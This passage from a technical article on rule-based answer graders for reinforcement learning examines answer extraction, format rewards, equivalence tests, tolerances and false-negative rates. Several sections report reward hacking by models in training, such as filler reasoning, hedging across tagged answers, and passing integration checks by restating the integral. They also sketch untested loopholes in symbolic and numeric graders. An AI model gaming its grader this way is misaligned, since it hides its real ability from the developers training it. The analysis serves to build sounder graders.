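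| Extractor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.703 | 0.964 |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 |
| Text inside answer tags | 0.957 | 0.314 |

Lenient extraction accepted 192 responses, 57 of which were wrong. The working in a word problem contains many small numbers, and one of them often matches the reference answer by chance. Almost every response the tag rule accepted was correct, but it missed over two-thirds of the correct responses, mostly because the untrained model had left out the tags.

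The model trained with last-number extraction did worst, although that rule looks like the obvious choice for a reward. The researcher trained the model separately with each extractor and had Claude score 50 test answers from each resulting model. The untrained model and the one trained with lenient extraction both got 46 per cent right, while the tag-trained model got 48 per cent and the last-number model got 32. The gap between 46 and 32 per cent is seven answers, from a single run of each kind on 100 training problems, and could well be chance. With random sampling instead of the model's most likely wording, accuracy measured by last-number extraction was highest after lenient training and lowest after tag training. The precision and recall figures are more reliable than this ranking because they follow directly from how each rule works.

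### Seven ways round a format

Models in training find gaps in the grading rules that their developers did not foresee. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The model had to reason inside one pair of tags and then name each inhabitant's type inside a pair of answer tags. The team "consistently observed reward hacking phenomena" under its early rules and listed seven of them.

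Four of the behaviors concern where the answer appears in the response. The model put its reasoning inside the answer tags, guessed repeatedly without proper reasoning, added irrelevant nonsense to the answer, or went back to thinking after answering. Each could exploit a loose extractor. A knights-and-knaves puzzle with three inhabitants has only eight possible solutions, so a policy that wrote out all eight would always satisfy a rule that accepts any match. Reasoning inside the answer tags has a similar effect if the grader only checks that the right statements appear there, because a discussion of whether Zoey is a knight or a knave will probably contain both statements.

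Two more hacks let the model avoid reasoning. It answered directly, or filled the reasoning section by repeating the question or writing phrases such as "thinking process here". The remaining item on the list is hardly a hack, because the model sometimes lost reward by putting a correct answer in a form that the program could not extract.

In response, the team tightened the format rules. Each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, the reasoning had to be genuine, and the conclusion had to be readable and extractable. A program can easily count tags, but it is much less clear how a rule could recognise genuine reasoning, beyond rejecting known filler phrases or very short sections.

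A correct format scored 1 and an incorrect one −1. If the format was correct, a fully correct answer added 2, a wrong one −1.5, and a missing or unreadable one −2. A well-formatted response therefore scored 3 if its answer was right, −0.5 if it was wrong, and −1 if it was missing or unreadable, so a policy that could not solve a puzzle still scored higher by giving a readable wrong answer than an unreadable one.

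Xie and colleagues call the result "nearly unhackable", but they do not say how often each behaviour occurred before or after the changes, so the claim rests on their reading of the outputs. Still, tricks with tags are unlikely to explain how the trained model solved 67 per cent of puzzles with eight inhabitants, a size it had never trained on and for which a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right.

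### Paying for the format itself

Many graders add a separate reward for following the format, as DeepSeek did. The GSM8K example in verl's *Implement Reward Function for Dataset* gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. verl's *Quickstart* gives that wrong answer 0, so it is worth checking which version is in use. OpenDILab's *grpo gsm8k geo3k tutorial* puts 10 per cent of the reward on format and 90 per cent on accuracy.

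GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the reward, so format can strongly affect training even if it earns only a tenth of the reward. Suppose none of eight rollouts solves a hard question and four of them follow the format. Those four get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the advantages are +1 and −1. A format reward of 1 would have produced the same advantages. On questions that the policy cannot solve, training therefore reinforces only the format, and does so at full strength.

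But if one rollout is correct and earns 1, while four others earn 0.1 and three earn 0, the advantages are about +2.62, −0.24 and −0.56. The update now pushes against the rollouts that only followed the format, though less than against the ones that did not follow it.

The same researcher who audited the extractors also trained the half-billion-parameter model with a reward for format but none for correct answers. Over 100 steps, the share of responses with proper tags rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy, measured by the last number, fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Accuracy was already down to 0.060 at step 20. By then 97 per cent of responses complied, so nearly every group had equal rewards and the model had little more to learn from them.

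This was one run with one very small model, 100 training problems and 50 evaluation problems, and a larger model might keep more of its ability. Some loss of ability is still easy to believe, because a format reward does not reinforce the steps that lead to a right answer.

A second run with the same setup rewarded only lenient accuracy, and compliance fell from 0.390 to 0.062. A third run weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. Compliance rose to 0.838, and last-number accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325, about as much as in the run that rewarded accuracy alone. So the format reward did not visibly reduce the accuracy gain when accuracy had the larger weight.

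A simpler arrangement makes format a condition of the reward. The grader in GitCode's *rule verifier* gives 1 only when the answer is right and the response has the required structure, so a policy cannot earn anything by format alone. However, correct answers in the wrong layout get the same 0 as wrong ones.

### What each remedy loses

Grading only the last boxed answer is the mildest remedy for responses that box several. The model gains nothing from extra boxes but can still correct itself. However, this rule marks some correct responses wrong, including those that box two solutions separately and those that add a boxed remark after the answer, such as a duration of `\boxed{1.5}` hours followed by its equivalent, `\boxed{90}` minutes. It also doesn't prevent a model from putting several candidates inside one box, which only the comparison step can reject.

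A grader that rejects any response with more than one box gives no credit for hedging across several boxed answers, but it also rejects honest corrections and harmless repetition, such as when a model boxes 12 at the end of its working and again in a closing summary. A less strict version accepts several boxes if they all agree. This allows repetition, provided that the grader treats 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number, but still rejects corrections. Developers who want to allow corrections can apply the rule only to the text after the reasoning section, where a model has less reason to change its answer.

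Xie and colleagues allow a single answer field, whose tags must appear exactly once. At first, this rule rejects every correct answer without tags. It can also reject a response whose reasoning mentions the tags, perhaps because the model is reminding itself of its instructions, since the program counts those mentions too. Some models never adapt well. When Xie and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it kept writing Python code blocks that broke their format, even after they penalised the habit.

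Structured output makes the model reply in JSON, which hosted services encourage. Software can force the model's output to be valid, so the answer field always exists. An integer-only field prevents the model from listing several candidates, but also from answering "no solution" or 1/2. A free-text field allows all of these.

JSON also treats the backslash as a special character. If the model writes `"\frac{1}{2}"` with a single backslash, a JSON parser reads `\f` as a control code for a page break, and the grader receives a page break followed by "rac{1}{2}". With `\sqrt{2}`, the parser reports an error instead. Both answers earn 0 even if they are correct.

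Requiring a format can also make the answers themselves worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports lower mathematics scores when models had to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX in a single turn, with a loss of 14 points in one XML configuration. Placing a field for the working before the answer field should help, because it lets the model calculate before it commits to an answer.

A strict rule is usually better for a training reward. The policy can learn a format quickly, so a strict rule rejects fewer correct answers as training goes on, whereas a loose rule keeps rewarding responses it should reject. The main risk with a strict rule is that too few rollouts follow the format early in training, and whole groups get no reward. A few worked examples in the prompt, or a short period of supervised training on the format, can reduce this risk.

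A strict rule makes progress look better than it is. In the tag-trained run, accuracy by the tag rule rose from 0.100 to 0.270 while the share of tagged responses rose from 0.417 to 0.890. If accuracy on tagged responses had stayed the same, the extra tags alone would have raised the score to about 0.21, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain. Last-number accuracy, which does not depend on tags, rose only from 0.265 to 0.282. As with lists, a second check that is not used for reward would reveal the difference.

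## When two answers count as the same

After extraction, the grader checks whether two short strings, the model's answer and the reference, are equal. Programmers use four tests for this. Raw string equality requires the strings to match character for character. Normalised equality applies the same clean-up to both strings before comparing them. Numeric equality converts both to numbers and accepts them if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. Symbolic equality converts both to formulas in an algebra program, usually the Python library SymPy, and accepts them if their difference simplifies to zero.

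The table shows the results of the tests on five pairs of answers. The clean-up here deletes spaces, commas and a final full stop, and converts letters to lower case. The numeric and symbolic tests use the cleaned strings.

| Model's answer | Reference | Raw string | Normalised string | Number | Symbolic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/2 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 12/36 | 1/3 | no | no | yes | yes |
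| 10,000 | 10000 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.5. | 0.5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| paris | Paris | no | yes | no verdict | yes |

The last "yes" is accidental, because the algebra program parses the city's name as a variable. Some parsers read adjacent letters as variables multiplied together. They would also match "pairs" with "Paris", since the order of multiplication does not matter.

Any clean-up rule that lets a correct answer pass can also let a wrong one pass. If the reference is the pair 3,4, for example, deleting commas lets the answer 34 pass. Ecosyste.ms lists "10 cm" to 10 among Math-Verify's conversions, and the same rule turns 10 km into 10. Some graders also try the reference multiplied and divided by 100, so that 50 per cent matches a reference of 0.5, but then 0.005 matches too. Others round numbers below 1 to two significant figures. If the code checks only that a number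 is less than 1, it also rounds every negative number, so −1,234 matches −1,180.

### Chaining the tests

Most mathematics graders run several tests in a row and accept the answer as soon as one succeeds. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a typical chain for MATH. The program normalises both answers under two conventions and accepts a match under either. If neither matches, it compares the answers as numbers with a tolerance of one in a million. If that also fails, it checks whether their symbolic difference is zero. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, uses two checkers in its training reward. One builds a set of equivalent expressions for each answer and checks whether the sets overlap, and the other is Math-Verify. The policy earns the reward if either checker accepts the answer.

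Adding a test to such a chain can remove false negatives or add false positives, but not the reverse, because no later test overturns an acceptance. The order of the tests still matters. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a grader that compares the model's parsed answer with the reference as plain text before it calls Math-Verify's comparison, because parsing the reference "can alter the mathematical expression".

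Even the symbolic test misses some equal formulas. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can decide, for every formula built from ordinary functions such as sines and exponentials, whether it equals zero. SymPy tries various rewriting rules and may fail to find one that works. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) therefore treats a symbolic rejection as inconclusive and has three language models decide by majority vote.

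Parsing probably causes more trouble than algebra, though. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that SymPy failed to match −4in to a reference −4ni, with the i in upright type. In another example, one denominator was written 1 + v² and the other v² + 1. The paper attributes both failures to the order of the terms. This seems unlikely, because SymPy itself sorts the terms of a sum and the factors of a product. The upright letters and the conditions written after the second formula, such as "for u > 0", are likelier causes.

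### How close is close enough

A tolerance can be absolute or relative. An absolute tolerance of 0.000001 accepts any answer within that distance of the reference. If the reference is 1/3, the model needs to write six decimal places. But if the reference is Planck's constant in standard units, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴, the same tolerance accepts 0.

A relative tolerance scales with the size of the reference answer. With a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, a grader accepts 0.33333 for 1/3 and rejects 0 for Planck's constant. When the reference is zero, the tolerance is also zero, so the grader gives no reward for an answer of 0.0000000000000001 caused by rounding error.

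Developers choose different rounding and precision settings, even when they use the same library. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, a wrapper for Math-Verify, rounds to 6 decimal places and compares with a precision of 15 by default. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes an environment that runs Math-Verify with a rounding of 10 and a precision of 5. In an example from Fireworks AI's *Math Evaluation*, the problem is to find the area of a circle of radius 3 cm, and the tolerance is 0.01 "to allow for slight differences in rounding". The reference is 28.27, so an answer of 28.5 earns 1 if the tolerance is relative and 0 if it is absolute.

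### An audit of four graders

Xin (2026) measured how much such choices matter in *Where the Verifier Fails*. Audits usually need someone to judge which answers are correct. Xin avoided this by starting from reference answers and rewriting them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop to \frac{1}{2} or writing 12/36 for 1/3. A grader that rejects such a rewrite is certainly wrong. Xin also made rewrites that do change the meaning, for example by adding 1 to the answer, and a grader that accepts one of these is also wrong.

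Of the audit's 4,990 reference answers, 2,990 came from GSM8K, MATH and a larger collection called Big-Math. Xin created the other 2,000 because sets and intervals are rare in the real collections. Applying 43 transformations in 14 categories and running four graders gave 307,420 verdicts. Two of the graders were Math-Verify, one set to look for LaTeX (the default) and the other for plain expressions such as 1/2. The third was a string normaliser derived from DeepSeek's mathematics work. The fourth was a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison with a relative tolerance of one in ten thousand, then SymPy.

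Xin scored each grader only on the categories it is supposed to handle. The last column below covers all 31,266 meaning-preserving pairs, using the rejection rates Xin reports separately for the excluded categories.

| Grader | Pairs scored | Accepted | Returned a verdict | Accepted, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | about 87% |
| SymPy cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
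| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | about 42% |

The inputs behind the range from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent were not quite identical, as the second column shows, although Xin describes the spread as "on identical inputs". The string normaliser leads only because its score leaves out 2,696 pairs, sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejects. When all the pairs are counted, it is level with the cascade. Xin concedes that deciding what each grader is meant to handle is a judgement call, and published the assignments so that others can dispute them.

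The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9 per cent of all 31,266 pairs, which include forms that the plain-expression setting is not meant to read. The disagreement still matters when comparing published results, because papers that report a Math-Verify score seldom mention the setting.

Both settings accepted \frac{1}{2} but rejected the same fraction when a full stop or line break followed it. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 per cent of the failures in the LaTeX setting and 74.1 per cent in the plain setting. Xin concludes that the problem is in cleaning up strings rather than in reading difficult mathematics, which would make it easy to fix.

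That conclusion depends partly on the mixture of tests. About half of the pairs (15,704 of 31,266) were whitespace and punctuation variants. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2 per cent of these, but it also rejected 37.5 per cent of the rewritten sets, which numbered only 634. If a developer's training questions often have sets as answers, sets would be as troublesome as full stops. Stripping a final full stop before the comparison is still worthwhile, since it takes one line of code.

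The other categories show how real programs handle the pairs in the first table. The LaTeX setting accepted every unreduced fraction, such as 12/36 for 1/3, while the plain setting and the string normaliser rejected them all and the cascade crashed on every one. When the rewrite replaced a fraction with a decimal, such as 1/2 with 0.5, the string normaliser rejected 25.4 per cent of the pairs and the plain setting rejected 19.1 per cent.

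### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

The cascade also accepted wrong answers. Suppose the reference is 10000 and the model answers 10001. The exact text test fails, so the program converts both strings to numbers and finds a difference of 1. This does not exceed the allowed difference of 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, so the grader gives a reward of 1 without running the symbolic test, which would have rejected the answer.

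| Reference | Model's answer | Difference | Allowed difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,240 | 1,241 | 1 | 0.124 | 0 |
| 9,998 | 9,999 | 1 | 0.9998 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 250,000 | 250,025 | 25 | 25 | 1 |

Xin tested four graders on 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference answer was larger. The other three graders rejected all 1,287. The cascade's overall error rate was 16.0 per cent, but this figure depends on the share of large references in the set.

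Mistakes of this size are common in counting problems, where a model may wrongly include an endpoint. Mathematics collections have many counting problems with answers above 10,000. The cascade rewards a wrong count reached by a right method on those problems, and once the reference reaches a million, it accepts any answer within 100. Training on this type of error can do lasting harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), models trained with a relative tolerance stayed below the level reached with exact grading.

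A programmer can fix the problem by comparing whole numbers exactly and applying the tolerance only when the reference has a decimal part. Rounding both numbers to a fixed number of decimal places, as CAMEL-AI's wrapper does, also distinguishes 10,000 from 10,001.

### Rejections and crashes

The cascade failed on 12.7 per cent of the meaning-preserving pairs, but it never marked a correct answer wrong. In every failure, the parser raised an error and the program returned no verdict. Xin ran each check in its own process with a five-second limit, which allowed crashes and timeouts to be recorded separately from rejections.

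The distinction between crashes and rejections matters most for wrong answers. If a grader crashes on every wrong answer in a category and the auditor counts the crashes as rejections, the grader's false positive rate there is zero even though it judged none of the answers. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs that received a verdict, and leaves a cell blank where coverage is zero. Crashes call for a better parser, but if the grader parses a correct answer and still rejects it, the equality rule needs to change.

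The audit has other limits besides its choice of categories. It has one author and covers only open-source graders. Xin says that the graders kept their order when the analysis was repeated without the made-up answers, but the top two changed places, with the cascade at 88.3 per cent and the string normaliser at 87.8. The gap between best and worst also shrank from 41 points to 31. Models do not write full stops, line breaks and unreduced fractions in the proportions that Xin's transformations produced, so 53.8 per cent is not an estimate of how many correct responses a training run would reward. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 for rule-based graders on models' own answers to mathematics questions. Xin trained no model, so the audit cannot show whether any of these errors changes what a policy learns.

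### What a grader pays when it has no verdict

In training, every rollout must be either scored or skipped, so someone has to decide how to score a grader crash. OpenAI gives 0 when a customer's Python grader raises an exception or returns an invalid value. inclusionAI, which develops the training system AReaL, also gives 0 for any exception in its mathematics grader. A grader from the company Prime Intellect gives 0 to any check that takes longer than five seconds, according to its documentation, *math rubric*.

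*RLVE* (2025) describes a large set of automatically generated training problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that the program cannot parse. In version 1.3.0 of Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, TRL skips questions with an unreadable reference answer. Version 0.25.0 instead compared unreadable answers as normalised text, according to Hugging Face.

| Grader | Event | Result |
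|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Python grader | exception or invalid value | 0 |
| inclusionAI, AReaL | exception | 0 |
| *math rubric* | check exceeds 5 seconds | 0 |
| *RLVE* | unreadable answer | −1 |
| Hugging Face, TRL 0.25.0 | unreadable answer or reference | comparison as text |
| Hugging Face, TRL 1.3.0 | unreadable reference | no score |
| Open-R1, March 2025 | unreadable reference | 1 |

A reward of 0 is reasonable when the model wrote something unreadable, and it teaches the model to write clearly. But if the parser fails on a correct and legible answer, the 0 is a false negative.

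If unreadable answers get a reward of −1, GRPO reinforces readable wrong answers on questions the policy cannot solve, so the penalty works like a separate format reward.

Skipping is the right choice when the reference is at fault, because no response could have earned a fair score. Skipping unreadable responses would be a poor choice, because a policy could then avoid a negative advantage on uncertain answers by writing something that made the parser fail. I have seen no report of a model learning this, but nothing in the method would prevent it.

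With a timeout, a correct but complicated answer may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Limits range from 5 seconds in Hugging Face's OpenEnv settings to 30 seconds in CAMEL-AI's wrapper and 2 minutes for OpenAI's Python grader. Having no limit is worse, since one awkward formula can hold up a whole batch. Skywork's developers dropped a grader called PRIME after finding that it occasionally stalled. According to Mintlify, TRL's accuracy reward automatically switches off its timeouts when it runs outside a program's main thread, because the mechanism they rely on would raise an error there.

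Whether two answers match can also depend on the software installed. The mathematics reward in PyTorch's reinforcement learning library checks for Math-Verify when it loads and compares answers differently if Math-Verify is missing, so the same training script may apply different rules on two computers.

### Handing the problem back

A grader that evaluates expressions may accept an answer the model hasn't finished calculating. If the model answers the pencil question with `\boxed{104 \times 12 - 8}`, a string comparison with 1240 fails, but a symbolic test passes because SymPy evaluates the expression as it parses it. This matters little in a word problem, where finding the right calculation is most of the task. But if the question only asks for 4,817 × 362, the model can copy that expression into the box and earn the full reward.

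*VERIFY-RL* (2026) trains models on calculus problems and gives a reward of 1.0 when SymPy simplifies the difference between the model's answer and the reference solution to zero. By default, SymPy's simplify function also evaluates any unevaluated derivatives in a formula. A model asked to differentiate x² sin x could therefore answer "the derivative of x² sin x" in LaTeX notation, and unless something filters such answers out, the grader would do the differentiation itself and get a difference of zero.

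The check in *RLVE* differentiates the model's answer to an integration problem and compares the result with the function in the question. The derivative of an unevaluated integral is, by definition, the function inside it, so if the parser accepts an integral sign, a model can also pass this check by restating the question.

These symbolic cases are hypothetical. The nearest documented case involves a numerical check. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) trained models with GRPO to solve integrals. Their grader picked five random points between −10 and 10, took an interval of length 0.1 around each, and compared the model's solution with a numerical integration of the original function. The two had to agree within 1 per cent on every interval. They found that in early versions, models could exploit the check with "trivial solutions (like the integration symbol itself)" and other degenerate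 answers. Presumably the program evaluated the restated integral the same way it evaluated the question, so the results agreed.

They added filters that reject such answers. They do not list the filters or say how often models used the trick, so the case shows that the loophole existed but not how quickly a policy finds it. Their tolerance leaves a smaller gap. If the solution is x³/3, an answer of 0.334x³ passes even though it is wrong by 0.2 per cent everywhere.

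A filter against this has to reject answers that leave the requested operation undone. For integration, the program can reject any answer that still contains an integral sign after parsing. For arithmetic, it can accept only a plain number. Such a rule is harder to write for "simplify this expression", because the unsimplified expression equals the right answer and differs only in form, and a symbolic test ignores form.

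### Agreeing on one way to write the answer

Many of these difficulties disappear if each answer has only one permitted spelling, known as a canonical form. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination has used one for decades. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. When the natural answer is a fraction, the question asks for something like m + n, where m/n is the fraction in lowest terms, so 1/3 becomes 4. The grader only has to compare two integers, which takes no tolerance, no algebra and hardly any parsing. An answer that is off by one fails however large it is, and an unevaluated expression such as 104 × 12 − 8 fails because it is not an integer literal.

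*RLVE* applies the same idea to other kinds of answer by specifying the format in the prompt. Depending on the problem, the model must give a single real number in decimal form, a line of sorted, space-separated numbers, or a grid with a fixed number of rows. Sorting removes the question of whether "3, −2" equals "−2, 3". A program generates these problems, so it can set the format in advance.

Converting existing questions to have integer answers can give different answers the same number. If a question asks for m + n for an answer m/n, a model that inverts 1/3 and gets 3 still reports 4. Asking for 100m + n would separate the two, as 103 and 301, but the question would look odd. The same problem arises when a developer checks a formula by asking for its value at one point. At x = 3, the correct answer x³/3 equals 9, but so does the wrong answer x². Asking for values at two or three points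 makes such a coincidence much less likely.

A conversion also gives the model one more step to get wrong. If it finds 12/36, forgets to reduce the fraction and reports 48 instead of 4, the grader rejects the response, though a reader would have accepted 12/36. Decimals can fail too. A model that takes π as 3.14 gets 28.26 for the circle whose reference area is 28.27, and exact comparison gives it no reward. Small integers are also easier to guess than formulas, so a policy that learns which totals come up most often can earn some reward without solving the problems. For questions that ask for a formula, such as deriving a probability density, a single number tests only part of the answer, and the developer must still choose between a symbolic test and a language model as judge.

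## Correct answers that rule-based graders reject

Testing a grader on rewritten reference answers shows which forms it cannot read, but not how often models write them. Researchers measure that by collecting model responses, judging each one by a better method, and counting the correct ones that the grader scored 0. Three teams published such counts for mathematics in 2025, and one of them also tested general science.

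### Recall on models' own answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics collections used in reinforcement learning. They gathered 8,000 responses from four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged whether each response agreed with the reference answer. Two people then judged 1,000 examples independently, and GPT-4o agreed with them closely: Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, was 0.93. (An earlier version of the study, first posted in May 2025, had the title *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*.)

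They tested three graders: verl's string matcher, a grader that Qwen's developers wrote for their own math evaluations, and Math-Verify. The table gives each grader's recall on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The science questions come from a fifth collection, WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance.

| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mathematics average | General science |
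|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl string matcher | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Precision was about 99 per cent or better for every grader on every mathematics collection, so an accepted answer was almost always right. In their introduction, Huang and colleagues give the average recall of rule-based graders as 86 per cent, but that is the figure for the verl string matcher alone. The other two graders convert LaTeX into formulas before comparing, and they miss about half as many correct answers as verl does.

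Rule-based graders reject some correct answers because they are written in a different form from the reference. One question asks for the number of points where a polygon's diagonals intersect. The reference is C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four of the polygon's n corners, and the model wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which is equal. For another question, the reference is π/4 and the model answered 45°. A program can match those two only if it uses the fact that the question is about an angle.

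The near-perfect precision probably depends on the answers being short. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes a test on questions whose answers are objects such as equations, sets and matrices. The researchers took 100 answers that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only OpenAI's o3 model accepted, and asked human annotators to judge them. The annotators agreed on 168, and o3 was right on 158 of those. At most 100 of the 168 were answers that Math-Verify had rejected, so it had accepted at least 68, and at least 58 of those were wrong. The sample contains only disagreements, so it does not give an error rate, but a developer who moves from numbers to matrices should not assume that the grader's only errors are still rejections of correct answers.

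### What 87,000 rejections looked like

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined responses that the PRIME grader had rejected. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of the roughly 250,000 problems in Big-Math four times, and PRIME rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. The team counted a rejection as an error only if two language models both judged the response correct. This gave 87,000 errors, or 38.5 per cent of the rejections. The team read 200 of these responses and found that one was actually incorrect.

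They sorted the causes into seven classes with 31 subclasses and had a language model label the affected questions. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation. Some of their examples follow.

| Difference | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Word in place of a comma | 1,3 | 1 and 3 |
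| Variable name | N=n | n |
| Interval or inequality | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Missing unit | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Rounding | 1.27% | 1.3% |

More than half of the rejections on problems from Chinese schools were wrong, the highest rate. In one of these problems, a travel agency rents two types of room, and the reference answer is a full sentence stating that an A room costs 240 yuan and a B room 210. The model boxed "240 yuan (A), 210 yuan (B)". The string, numeric and symbolic tests can't match this to the reference, which isn't a number or a formula. The error comes as much from the data as from the grader, and a developer could fix the data by storing "240, 210" and asking for the prices in that order.

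When the reference answer is rounded, a grader can also reject a more accurate answer. In one problem, the model must find how long two workers take to finish a job together if one takes 12 days alone and the other takes 14. The reference is 6.46 days, and the model gave the exact answer, 84/13. The two differ by about 2.4 parts in 10,000, so even a grader with a relative tolerance of one in 10,000 would reject the exact answer.

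The last row of the table is more debatable, since many teachers would mark 1.3 per cent wrong if the answer is 1.27. Xu and colleagues also list a case where the reference names its constants α and β and the model calls them a and b. The number of rejections counted as errors therefore depends partly on how lenient the judges are. But because two judges must agree, the count leaves out every correct response that either of them misread.

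### Two rates that share a name

Xu and colleagues' 38.5 per cent is not directly comparable with the 14 per cent for verl's string matcher, because the two figures have different denominators. The 14 per cent is a false negative rate, the share of correct responses that the grader rejects (1 minus recall). Xu and colleagues' figure is the share of rejected responses that were actually correct.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, and the grader has a recall of 0.86 and accepts no wrong answers. The grader accepts 602 of the correct answers and rejects the other 98, a false negative rate of 14 per cent. It also rejects the 300 wrong answers, so about 25 per cent of its 398 rejections are errors.

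In general, if c is the share of responses that are correct and r is the recall, and the grader has no false positives, then

share of rejections that are correct = c(1 − r) ÷ (1 − cr)

The next table holds recall at 0.90 and changes only how good the model is.

| Responses that are correct | False negative rate | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 70% | 10% | 19% |
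| 86% | 10% | 38% |
| 95% | 10% | 66% |

The fourth row is close to Xu and colleagues' data. They sampled about a million responses, of which PRIME rejected 226,000 and accepted roughly 774,000. Adding the 87,000 it wrongly rejected gives 861,000 correct responses, so PRIME rejected about 10 per cent of the correct ones. The true rate may be slightly higher, because the 226,000 rejections exclude responses without a box.

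The third measurement agrees well with this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared graders on MATH-500. According to Gupta and Joshi, its rule-based grader rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a grader rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. So on mathematics with mostly short answers, the rule-based graders in all three studies reject between 7 and 14 per cent of a strong model's correct answers.

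Published work sometimes confuses the two rates. Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that over 38 per cent of "model-generated responses" suffer from false negatives, but by their counts the share of all responses is about 9 per cent. Xin cites "false-negative rates near 38%" and credits them to Cai and colleagues, who measured 10.4 per cent. Xin also treats the audit of constructed rewrites as a lower bound on the 38 per cent figure. It can't be a lower bound on the corrected figure of about 10 per cent, because three of Xin's four graders failed on a larger share of the rewrites.

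The mistake could also affect training, because some methods that correct the training update for grader errors take the false negative rate as an input. A developer who entered 0.38 instead of 0.10 would overcorrect.

### Why recall falls as models improve

Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify's recall was lower on answers from stronger models. It averaged 0.92 on the two reasoning models and was higher on the two that write short solutions.

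Recall falls for stronger models largely because it counts only correct responses, and a weak model's correct responses are mostly answers to easy questions. Suppose half the answers in a collection are plain numbers and half are long expressions, and a grader accepts 98 per cent of correct numbers but only 70 per cent of correct expressions. If a weak model solves 60 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second, the grader's recall on its responses is 94 per cent. If a stronger model solves 95 and 70 per cent, recall drops to 86 per cent. The grader accepts each kind of correct answer at the same rate as before, but expressions make up a larger share of the stronger model's correct answers.

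Rule-based graders also reject more correct answers when the questions are more varied, because someone has to write a rule for each unit, notation and phrase that might appear, and the number of these grows with the number of subjects. On the general science questions, even the best of the three graders rejected 42 per cent of correct answers, and verl's string matcher rejected 65 per cent. A grader with 0.95 recall on MATH may therefore still reject many correct answers in chemistry.

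Something similar may happen within a training run. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, one general and one specialised in mathematics, on 5,000 hard questions. They used PRIME for the reward and had language models check the rollouts afterwards. PRIME wrongly rejected up to about 20 per cent of rollouts. By the end of training, it had wrongly rejected at least one rollout for 46.7 per cent of the questions with the general model and 50.5 per cent with the mathematics model. Xu and colleagues suggest that the policy explores more varied answer formats as it trains. But this cumulative count can only go up, so its rise is weak evidence that the grader was getting worse.

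The two-rates table gives a firmer reason to distrust rejections late in training. Even if recall stays at 0.90, rejections go from nearly always justified to wrong more than a third of the time as the policy improves from 30 to 86 per cent correct.

### Rechecking only the rejections

If a rule-based grader rarely accepts wrong answers but often rejects correct ones, one can keep its acceptances and have a small language model recheck its rejections. Huang and colleagues call this a hybrid verifier. Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, to recheck the answers that PRIME rejects.

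In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, without further training, to recheck answers that Math-Verify had rejected. On the DeepScaleR collection, this raised recall from 0.935 to 0.968 and lowered precision from 0.995 to 0.986. The small model recovered about half of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, but three in ten of the rejected answers it accepted were wrong.

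Even so, it helped in training. The table lists each team's runs comparing a rule-based grader with the same rule plus a rechecking model. All the runs used GRPO and 7-billion-parameter policies.

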